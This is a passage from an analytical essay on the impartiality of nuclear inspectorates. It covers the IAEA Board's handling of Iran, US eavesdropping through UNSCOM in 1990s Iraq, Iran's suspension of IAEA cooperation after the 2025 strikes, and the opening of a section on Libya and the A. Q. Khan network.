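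### A biased Secretariat and a political Board

A biased Secretariat would treat similar evidence differently depending on the country. It might pursue weak tips about one state and ignore strong ones about another, or describe the same lapse more harshly for one state than for another. A political Board could treat similar violations differently even if the reports it received were fair. Votes can show how the Board behaves, but they are weak evidence about the staff, since governors may support a poor report or oppose a good one for their own reasons.

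The charge of bias is largely correct when applied to the Board. Its members did not find South Korea or Egypt in breach in 2004 and 2005, although the Secretariat had reported undeclared nuclear work in both. India voted for a finding against Iran that it had called unjustified. But political judgement has also helped accused states, including Iran, which avoided a finding for more than a year.

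The IAEA's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report it until 9 September 2026. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors of the September resolution listed the delays and said the Board had put off its duty at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to choose a different path. They told their colleagues that the inspectors had done their job and "it's time that the Board do the same". The European Union likewise described the report as a procedural step that the statute required.

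This weakens the claim by China, Russia and Iran that the referral had no legal basis. It also makes the referral harder for its sponsors to present as purely technical, because if reporting was compulsory, delaying it for 15 months was a diplomatic choice, and so was ending the delay. The practical stakes were modest because Russia and China could veto any new measures in the Security Council, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) pointed out.

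The governments that vote to censure Iran take care to distinguish the Board from the Secretariat. In the June 2025 resolution, reproduced in Iran Watch's *IAEA Board Resolution* (2025), the Board commended the staff's "professional, independent and impartial efforts". NAM uses nearly the same words, so both camps invoke the Secretariat's authority but disagree about how the Board should act on the Secretariat's reports. Praise from either side is poor evidence of impartiality, because each has an interest in appearing to defend the inspectors.

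The Board can also influence the work of even unbiased staff by deciding which questions they must answer. In June 2024 it warned Iran that it might need a comprehensive assessment of the country's past and present undeclared activities. That November, 19 governments on the Board voted to request one, and the resulting report of May 2025 provided grounds for the finding of non-compliance.

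## Keeping inspection data from the states that supply tips

Inspectors who search a country's military sites learn things that its enemies would like to know, such as who guards a building and how officials communicate. In the 1990s the United States obtained much of this kind of information through the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders had approved some of this intelligence gathering, but apparently not all of it.

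### An inspectorate on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear work. Many inspectors and Council members expected the job to take about a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM. The Council gave UNSCOM no regular UN budget, and for years it relied on "handouts, especially from Washington", as Crossette (1999) put it in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*.

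Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told Krasno (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, that governments chose and paid the professional staff, including Buchanan himself, whom the British Foreign Office had supplied. The UN paid the secretaries and accountants, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for their costs in Iraq. France donated protective suits, Germany provided helicopters and the United States gave laboratory equipment.

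UNSCOM also had to borrow expertise. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in 1991 to help set up its analysis unit. In an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, he pointed out that the UN had nobody who could interpret spy-plane photographs. People with that skill worked for military or civilian intelligence services. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, made the same point about weapons specialists, telling Crossette that "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts". UNSCOM had no way to vet the people it received.

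The presence of intelligence officers was therefore neither secret nor an abuse in itself, and the Council had told all governments to assist. But analysts on loan still worked for their governments. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who ran UNSCOM from 1997, told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that some of his staff leaked assessments to their governments. He said he was not talking about Americans. According to commission officials whom Crossette interviewed, Russians apparently warned Iraq of inspections in the early years.

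### How the intelligence partnership grew

American help began in late 1991 with planning searches for hidden missiles. In 1992 the US Air Force lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and its crew, according to TIME magazine. Ritter wanted more help with the photographs than American agencies would give, so he turned to Israel, which began working with UNSCOM in July 1995. The US government approved each transfer of U-2 film. Israel also supplied tips about Iraqi purchases abroad. A tip in September 1997 led UNSCOM to work with British and Romanian intelligence to stop Iraq from buying missile equipment in Romania.

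Ritter says UNSCOM would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995 without Israel. He arranged the partnership, so he had reason to rate it highly. But he also points out that a second supplier made UNSCOM less dependent on Washington. The drawback was that this supplier was another of Iraq's enemies.

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and revealed how systematically Iraq had hidden its weapons work. The forces that moved the weapons and documents around also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who eavesdropped on them might learn where he was sleeping as well as where Iraq kept a missile. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman, recognised the problem and says he told members of the Security Council about it in early 1997.

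### Approved interception and the hidden operation

American newspapers described the interception in early 1999, relying heavily on unnamed officials. The table separates the operations according to what UNSCOM had approved.

| Operation | Who approved it at UNSCOM | Who received the material |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors carried recording equipment, 1996–97 | Ekeus | Analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States |
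| Americans ran automatic equipment, from March 1998 | Butler, according to Ritter, though Butler denied handing over control | The United States, which passed part of it to UNSCOM |
| Americans hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's video system, from 1996 | Nobody, according to The Washington Post | The United States |

Ekeus approved the first interceptions to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to move contraband. Analysts abroad had to decode them, so they came back too late to help during the inspection, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. This practice did not restrain the foreign analysts,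 who also had the recordings.

UNSCOM soon had trouble obtaining its own data. In September 1996 Ekeus gave the director of the CIA a memo complaining that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January but had been "denied access to the data", according to Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*. The memo is some of the best evidence in the affair because the head of the inspectorate wrote it at the time, more than two years before the scandal.

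The United States took over the work in March 1998. American officials said that inspectors would have been in danger if Iraq had caught them with the equipment. Ritter said Washington "bullied their way in" because it wanted control. Both motives are plausible. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but under the new system recordings went to the National Security Agency, the American interception service, which sent Butler and Duelfer transcripts of the relevant parts and kept the rest. UNSCOM's officials grew so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the agency's headquarters to inspect the raw material.

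Ritter complained that by the time he resigned in August 1998, UNSCOM had received no briefings on what the new system collected. But Washington had barred him from seeing the material, so he may not have known what Butler received.

A more serious charge concerns a hidden operation. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians who installed a video link for UNSCOM had secretly equipped it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the interception the US government had already confirmed, this operation was unknown to UNSCOM and its purpose was unrelated to banned weapons.

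Ritter's account partly supports the report. He says he discovered what he thought was American spying that Ekeus did not know about, and took it to Duelfer, who advised him to stop digging. Ritter gave Duelfer a memo but did not tell Ekeus, explaining that he was "American, above all else". He admits that he could have misread what he saw, and he would not say whether it was the operation the newspaper described.

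Ritter also says nine covert CIA operatives served on an inspection team in June 1996, while the United States was backing a plot to overthrow Saddam. He has no direct evidence that they helped the plotters, and he says they did the work UNSCOM needed.

### Denials and what they covered

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post quoted confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, who said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States spy on Saddam's security forces. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that "we have only rumours" and that overseeing UNSCOM was the Security Council's job, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Some of Annan's advisers told the newspaper that Annan was trying to pressure Butler to resign, but the spokesman denied that he was. If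 the advisers were right, Annan's circle had a motive for spreading the story, which is a reason to treat it carefully.

But American officials soon confirmed much of the story. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that on 6 January the officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors and called it a byproduct of the search for weapons. Within two days they had also confirmed the interception and said that Washington kept what UNSCOM did not need. These admissions are more persuasive than the anonymous accusations because the American government had the most reason to deny the story.

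A White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told about the hidden operation. He did say that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to change Iraq's regime, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* His statement did not rule out using that intelligence to plan air strikes, and it did not cover anything the United States had gathered for itself.

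Ekeus and Butler both said they knew of no such operation, which fits the newspaper's account that nobody told them. Butler told Scoblic that he had approved some technical help and refused proposals that might have compromised UNSCOM. He called the idea that Washington had co-opted him a joke. He accepted that people had "credibly argued" that the Americans added something to the equipment, but could not say whether they had.

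### The bombing of December 1998

American and British forces bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998, after UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff. Three weeks later, newspapers reported that information obtained through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets, as Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts. Lynch's article, one of those reports, was more cautious. It called the connection unclear but noted that the bombs hit the headquarters of security organisations UNSCOM had studied, and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's protection.

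US officials conceded to TIME that the intercepts could reveal possible targets. One intelligence official said the intercepts had helped "only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq in many other ways.

The United States therefore had information from the inspections about organisations that it bombed. Nobody has publicly shown that it chose a particular target because of UNSCOM. The match between the targets and UNSCOM's interests is weak evidence, because any air force planning to weaken Saddam would have targeted his main security headquarters. The private home is more suggestive, but American intelligence could have found it in other ways.

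### Four years without inspectors

Iraq's break with the inspectors began before the revelations. It stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, then let inspectors back for a few weeks before the air strikes. The scandal made another return much harder. After the strikes, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM have a new leader and structure, and in the week the stories appeared, it ruled out inspections of any kind.

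Iraq also used the allegations as an excuse, according to the Arms Control Association. The Security Council had been divided since 1997 over how much was left to find, with Russia and France pressing for looser monitoring and an end to sanctions. The spying gave UNSCOM's opponents an argument that its supporters found hard to answer, so it goes too far to say that political problems in the Council were the "only reason" UNSCOM failed, a view recorded by Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Ritter also blamed the American policy of keeping sanctions until Saddam fell, which gave Iraq little reason to cooperate.

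In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Council's resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so even insiders accepted that the system of loaned staff had to change. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. Inspectors returned in November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

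### Blix's rules for the new commission

UNMOVIC employed its headquarters staff on long-term UN contracts and hired inspectors from a roster on short-term ones. In *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix told Scoblic and Rice that he would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. He also recruited from a wider range of countries.

One specialist would receive all intelligence and assess it critically, and only that person and Blix had an automatic right to see it. Blix had the impression that UNSCOM had let intelligence in through many routes. A supplier could decide whether inspectors might use its information for a visit or a question. This protected sources, but it also let the supplier stop inspectors from asking Iraq about a tip.

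Blix wanted intelligence sharing to be a "one-way street", with suppliers getting nothing in return. He said inspectors were looking for banned weapons and that it was not their job to find out where Saddam was or where Iraq kept its anti-aircraft guns.

Some information still reached the states that supplied tips. Blix accepted that inspectors might have to tell intelligence services what interested them, which can reveal what the inspectors already know. UNMOVIC also reported its findings to the Security Council, where the United States and Britain had permanent seats. But Russia and China received the same reports, so this was fairer than a private channel to one government.

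### How the rules worked in 2002 and 2003

Blix told Pomper and Kerr in June 2003, in *Interview with Hans Blix*, that UNMOVIC had shown inspectors could work with intelligence agencies and remain independent of them. Iraqi officials still occasionally called the inspectors spies, but never refused them access, though they had often refused it to UNSCOM.

He was assessing his own work, and inspections had lasted less than four months. The threat of war probably did more than the staffing rules to make Iraq admit inspectors. The rules also could not stop a government from spying on the UN by other means. Clare Short, a former British minister, later said that British agents had bugged Annan's office before the invasion, according to IPS's *U.S. Spying Worldwide May Come Under U.N. Scrutiny* (2013).

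Critics had warned that a one-way rule would cost inspectors information. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, called a complete cut-off "shortsighted". It argued that a government which learns whether its tip was right can drop a bad source and send better information next time. If inspectors report finding foreign equipment, the country that made it can also prosecute whoever exported it illegally. The institute wanted a controlled exchange limited to the inspectors' mandate.

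UNMOVIC received little intelligence at first, and Blix had to ask senior American officials for more. The supply improved after the Security Council ordered Iraq to readmit inspectors in November 2002, although Blix's rule against sharing inspection data in return had not changed. Washington's willingness to share intelligence therefore seems to have depended more on its policy towards Iraq than on what it got back.

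The tips were also poor. Inspectors visited many of the suggested sites and found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. Feedback might not have improved the tips, since American agencies largely ignored what the IAEA's team did send back. Because Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, the episode cannot show how much a one-way rule would hinder inspections when there are weapons to find.

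Limited feedback would keep most of the benefit. Inspectors could tell a state that supplied a tip whether the equipment it described was in the building, without handing over floor plans, guards' names or recordings. They could record each answer for the Board or Council to examine.

### Signs of return flow

Outsiders cannot read an inspectorate's files, but they can find out who pays its staff and who may dismiss them. They should also ask whether one government decides who can do a particular job. Ritter told The Village Voice, for *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that after the American takeover only people with US security clearances could take part in the interception.

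A stronger warning sign is that inspectors cannot read the data they have collected. Both Ekeus's memo and the partial transcripts of 1998 showed this problem. An inspectorate should hold the complete original of any data it gathers, and its own technicians should be able to open and test every device it uses. Equipment that keeps transmitting after the inspectors leave is probably serving someone else. Accounts conflict on whether UNSCOM's equipment did so. Lynch's sources believed the listening was continuing in January 1999, but TIME reported that departing staff had carried the devices out in their baggage.

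Inspectors' questions can also suggest that they are gathering intelligence unrelated to the inspection. A team looking for chemical weapons has little reason to ask about a president's movements or the range of an air-defence radar. After an attack, investigators should look for targets that only the inspectors could have known about, such as an unmarked room deep inside a building they had visited. Damage to a large plant visible in commercial satellite images is almost no evidence of a leak.

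An accusation from the inspected state is weak evidence on its own. Iraq was right that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence, but it also claimed that UN staff had spread germs to infect its people. Iran's similar charge against the IAEA needs the same checks on who held the data and what the attackers could have learned from other sources.

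## Iran's suspension of inspections after the 2025 attacks

On 2 July 2025, eight days after Israel and the United States stopped bombing its nuclear sites, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian officials accused the Agency of supplying a pretext for the attacks, failing to condemn them, and passing secrets to Israel. The last accusation is the most serious, but Iran has published less evidence for it than for the other two.

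### From the May 2025 report to the second war

Most of the dates in the table come from two IAEA reports, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The parliamentary vote is from JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*.

| Date | What happened | Effect on inspections |
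|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The Agency reported on Iran's undeclared sites | None |
| 12 June | The Board found Iran in non-compliance; Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day |
| 13 June | Israel attacked | The Agency stopped all inspections |
| 22 June | The United States bombed three nuclear sites | The Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month |
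| 2 July | The suspension law took effect, after 221 of the 223 lawmakers present had voted for it | No inspections until 27 August |
| 9 September | Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume | Iran admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites |
| 28 September | UN sanctions returned | Some visits continued |
| 20 November | The Board passed another resolution; Iran ended the Cairo agreement | Iran still admitted inspectors to undamaged sites |
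| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | The Agency stopped inspections |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant | Bushehr only |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council | Bushehr only |

The inspectors left because the Agency withdrew them, not because of the law. The Agency says it did so for their safety, and Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, also called the withdrawal the Agency's own decision. An anonymous Tehran analyst published by the Stimson Center wrote that Iran expelled them on 4 July, but by the Agency's account they had already left.

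Neither side published the Cairo agreement, and *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that its signatories described it differently. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of inspection procedures, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the two sides still had to discuss access. European governments objected that it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. According to the IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran counted 11 inspections since late August, but none took place at a bombed site.

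Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo agreement when the sanctions returned, but formally ended it only on the day of the Board's November resolution. Najafi had warned governors that the resolution would damage cooperation. But by then Iran had gone ten weeks without sending the report it had promised in Cairo on the bombed sites.

Diplomacy did not restore access in 2026 either. Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the second war began two days later. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that in June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and that Grossi said inspections would go ahead. But a senior Iranian diplomat said that access to the bombed sites would have to wait for a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held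 with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites when the Board met in November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

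### What the law demands

Under the law, cooperation may resume once Iran has assurances that others will respect its sovereignty and territory and that its nuclear sites and scientists will be safe. Iran also wants full recognition of its rights under Article IV of the NPT, which it says include enriching uranium. Governments disagree about whether the treaty gives that right. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran must confirm that these conditions have been met, and the Supreme National Security Council must approve. Darya Dolzikova sets out these terms in *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute.

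Until then, the law forbids new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the Agency, according to the Stimson Center's analyst. In practice, it has allowed cooperation with official permission. Iran told the Agency in November 2025 that all cooperation depended on Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which could evidently approve some visits and refuse others.

Dolzikova points out that it is unclear who should give Iran its assurances. The Agency cannot give them, because it cannot restrain an attacker. Only Israel and the United States can promise not to bomb Iran again, so the law makes inspections depend on governments that the inspectors do not control. Iran, China and Russia made this dependence explicit in November 2026 when, according to Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), they asked for an end to attacks, the removal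 of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur.

The Agency replies that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Its legal position is strong, since a state normally cannot use its own legislation to avoid its treaty obligations. Iran's practical argument is more persuasive. Najafi told the Board in 2025 that the damaged sites were probably contaminated inside and unsafe even for Iranian technicians. That could justify a delay at a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran later kept inspectors out of undamaged laboratories. According to the four Western governments, Grossi had repeatedly said by November 2026 that no technical obstacle remained at the bombed sites.

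### Whether the report supplied a pretext

Israel used the report of 31 May 2025 to argue for action. Prime Minister Netanyahu's office responded that "the international community must act now to stop Iran", according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*. Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks later.

Iran's Permanent Mission had complained about the report before the attack, in a note of 3 June. It said that the main assessments came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, a country that was sabotaging Iranian sites and killing Iranian scientists. The Jerusalem Post also reported that much of the evidence came from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. To the extent that it did, Israel was citing the Agency in support of claims it had supplied itself, and readers could easily have counted one source as two.

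But "entirely" is wrong, because inspectors also had uranium particles from their own samples. The Agency reported that it had no credible indication of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme under way in Iran. That statement weakened the case that Iran was about to build a bomb, and Iran quoted it in its own defence.

The timing looks less suspicious because the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) records that the Board had asked for the assessment by spring 2025 at the latest. The staff therefore did not choose the date to suit an attack in June. Some of the governments behind the request may still have hoped to use the assessment against Iran.

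Dolzikova rejects the accusation that politics drove the report's conclusions. She has criticised Grossi for being too outspoken, but she notes that the Agency had raised these concerns under several Directors General. She thinks Iran's complaint has more substance when it is directed at the Board, where the United States and its European allies sponsored the resolution and governors split over it. She adds that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking.

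Her reply answers the claim that the staff invented a case against Iran. It is less effective against the claim that the report was useful to Israel, because even an old and accurate finding can serve as a pretext. But Iran would have to show that Israel might have held back without the report, and it has not. The Board's vote is an even less likely cause, since the attack began the next day and a 12-day air campaign takes longer than that to plan.

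Iranian state media say the same thing happened before the second war. The Agency circulated a report on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack, and Reuters observed in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026) that Washington could use it to support its case. But the report came out then because a Board meeting was due the following week. The Agency was reporting to the Board every quarter, so an attack on almost any date would have followed a report by three months or less.

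### Whether the Agency passed secrets to Israel

Three days before the first attack, Iran's Fars news agency published a much graver accusation, citing an unnamed intelligence source. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, the source said captured Israeli files showed that the Agency had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars added that the Agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

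The first files that Iranian media published, on 12 June, did not show this. One was a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the Agency, Merav Zafary-Odiz, apparently asked Grossi for a meeting, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Grossi was not yet head of the Agency, and requesting meetings is a normal part of an ambassador's work. Other files concerned a 2020 panel discussion at the University of Washington. In one email, Zafary-Odiz worried that she would have to ignore Israel's nuclear programme while an academic on the panel discussed it, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

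Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, doubted that the files were authentic. Iran had released screenshots, which conceal the data that would help date an email, and the pages had Persian-Arabic numbering. Iranian hackers had previously broken into academics' accounts, so the emails might not have come from Israel's archives. Even if every file was genuine, neither news report describes an Iranian letter to the Agency or a list of scientists among them. Iran said it had captured a vast quantity of documents, so it may hold better evidence, but it had a strong reason to publish any such evidence after the attacks.

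Israel could also have learned the scientists' names elsewhere. The intelligence files that Iran disputed in 2008 already contained names, which intelligence services had given to the inspectors.

The Agency does not appear to have answered the Fars story directly, but it has admitted a smaller lapse. After visiting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of design information back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the Agency's office at the plant. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. It said the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The United States bombed Fordow four weeks later. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors. The Agency called this unjustified, saying the incident had not breached confidentiality.

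This is the best-documented part of Iran's case, because the Agency agrees on the main facts. Inspectors mistakenly carried sensitive papers out of Iran, and the public has only the Agency's account of how sensitive they were. Nothing published shows that the United States or Israel saw them. Western intelligence had discovered Fordow years before these inspectors visited, so its bombing is not in itself evidence of a leak.

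Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that attackers had hit its new plant at Isfahan, but inspectors never learned exactly where the plant was. If it was hit, as Iran says, the attackers did not get its precise location from inspectors. The other bombed plants were already well known, so it is hard to tell from the choice of targets whether anyone in the Agency had helped the attackers.

None of this rules out a leak. An inspectorate's leaders may not know what a staff member or a foreign service is doing, as the hidden American operation inside UNSCOM suggests. Iran raised a new worry in November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran wrote to the Agency stressing that nobody should disclose or exploit its confidential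 information. The worry is reasonable, because the reward gives anyone with access to the Agency's files a motive to sell them.

The Agency's accusation that Iran had obtained its confidential papers is also hard to check, because the Agency did not publish its evidence or explain how Iran had obtained the papers. The May 2025 report cited "conclusive evidence", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that this "dates to a few years ago", as JNS reported. Tehran called the accusation slanderous and unsubstantiated, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*.

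The Agency's accusation still deserves more weight than the Fars story, because the Agency made it formally and in its own name. But the accusation is awkward for the Agency, because if Iran could obtain inspectors' confidential documents, a larger intelligence service probably could too, with or without help from inside.

### Whether the Agency failed to condemn the attacks

On the day Israel attacked, Grossi told the Board that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. He recalled General Conference resolutions stating that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's statute. He reported that Israel had launched the operation but did not say that it had broken the law, although that follows from the resolutions if the sites were peaceful. According to the IAEA (2026), he took a similar approach after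 the second war began, recalling the resolutions and calling on all parties to show restraint.

Iran wanted the Agency to name and blame the attackers. In November 2026 its foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that the Agency admitted the attacks had disrupted inspections but would not identify "military aggression" as the main cause (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). The Agency did avoid assigning blame, but Iran is wrong to suggest that the Agency was indifferent to the attacks.

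Dolzikova notes that Grossi had also refused to blame Russia directly for breaches of nuclear safety at Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant, to Ukraine's great frustration. Western governments would have welcomed a statement blaming Russia, so his caution over Iran does not look like a favour to them.

The charge of double standards is much stronger against Western governments than against Grossi. In 2023 the General Conference adopted a resolution that criticised Russian military activity at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Najafi complained in November 2025 that Western governments would not mention the attacks on Iran in the resolution they had drafted. The Security Council had condemned the raid on Osirak, but this time one of the attackers, the United States, had a veto.

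An analyst at the Stimson Center called the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes the "final straw" for Iran. A harsher statement might have calmed some anger in Tehran, but it would not have met the law's requirement for physical security.

### Openness without protection

Iran has a better argument, which would hold even if no inspector had leaked anything and the report had been fair. Its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were under safeguards when they were attacked. The attackers were Israel, which is outside the NPT, and the United States, one of the treaty's recognised nuclear powers. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked France's president what guarantee there was against another attack "even if we cooperate". Dolzikova calls this an entirely reasonable question.

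She fears that other states will decide that openness makes them less safe. Inspections could help an enemy find targets, and inspectors' findings could help it justify bombing them. The second war strengthened the argument, because it began while Iran was admitting inspectors to undamaged sites and negotiating with Washington.

One answer is that Iran had not been fully open, so the 2025 attacks do not show what happens to a state that hides nothing. Iran had stopped applying the additional protocol and had left questions about undeclared uranium unanswered. Dolzikova doubts, however, that complete openness would have stopped Israel or the United States. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports her view, since the inspectors' findings did not prevent it.

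Secrecy has not been a reliable defence either. Israel destroyed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007, and Iran says attackers also hit the plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited. If some of Iran's uranium survived, depth probably protected it more than secrecy did. Davenport reports that Iran had probably moved its most highly enriched uranium to tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for American bombs to destroy. A state that feared an attack might conclude that it should dig deeper, whether or not it admitted inspectors.

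A state accepts intrusive inspections partly because it expects to be safer once other governments are reassured. Although the treaty never promised that inspections would protect a site, a state has less reason to accept them if its enemies ignore what inspectors find.

Dolzikova suggests giving safeguarded nuclear facilities special protection in international law to reward states that stay in good standing. She acknowledges that this would limit the use of force against a state that was about to build a bomb. It would also make the Board's votes more consequential. If protection depended on good standing, Iran could have lost it through the non-compliance vote of 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and the governors would in effect have been deciding whether other states could lawfully bomb Iran.

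### What inspectors no longer know

The Agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent enriched, and the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to the Associated Press (2025).

The Agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. By late November 2026, it had not checked Iran's stock of this material for more than 17 months. In June 2026, it told the Board that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium, which had come to a total of about 9.9 tonnes before the attacks. It also could not tell whether Iran was still enriching.

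If inspectors returned to the sites, they could not immediately account for the uranium, because the Agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them connect the material they find to their last measurement. If they found less uranium than they expected, Iran could say that the bombing had scattered or buried the rest. Inspectors might need years of excavation and sampling to check this claim.

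Inspectors also know almost nothing about the enrichment plant that Iran declared on the eve of the war. In November 2026 the Agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Some gaps predate the attacks, however. The Agency was already unsure how many centrifuges Iran had because it had lost access to the country's centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

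Iran could fill part of the gap without admitting inspectors by sending the written account of its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires. Its fear of leaks may help explain why it has not. On the day Israel attacked, Araghchi told Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer to a new location. If Iran did move uranium, Israel could learn the new location from a leaked copy of an honest declaration. Iran would still have a legal duty to declare the move, but this risk shows why even an unproven accusation about leaks can obstruct inspections. The Agency has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

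In February 2026 the Agency saw regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnel entrance in satellite images, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran was more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than before the June 2025 attacks, according to Odisha Bytes' *Report Challenges White House Claim That Strikes Fully Degraded Iran's Nuclear Programme*. Inspectors cannot test that judgement while Iran keeps them out. The suspension has therefore made other governments rely more on American and Israeli intelligence about Iran, even though Iran says they should not trust it.

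## Libya and the Khan network, where intelligence was accepted

In January 2003 Libya's foreign minister dismissed talk of a Libyan nuclear weapons programme as "CIA propaganda". In December Libya admitted that it had one, and the following March the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance without a vote. The accusation came from the American and British intelligence services, which were badly wrong about Iraq at the same time. The case is a problem for anyone who wants inspectors to ignore Western intelligence. The services' main claim about Libya was true, but they were selective here too.

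### How the CIA and MI6 tracked Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan was the best-known scientist in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. From the 1970s he bought centrifuge technology for Pakistan through European middlemen, and he later used some of the same people to sell it to other countries. Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) describes how the CIA and Britain's MI6 pursued him. Tobey served on President Bush's National Security Council staff and relies heavily on officials who took part, so he tends to see the operation as they did.

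George Tenet, then director of the CIA, had to decide when to act against the Khan network. If the CIA acted on its first fragments of information, the network might lose a few members and recover. By waiting, the CIA learned about front companies, finances and factories on three continents, but Khan kept delivering centrifuges to his customers, including Iran.

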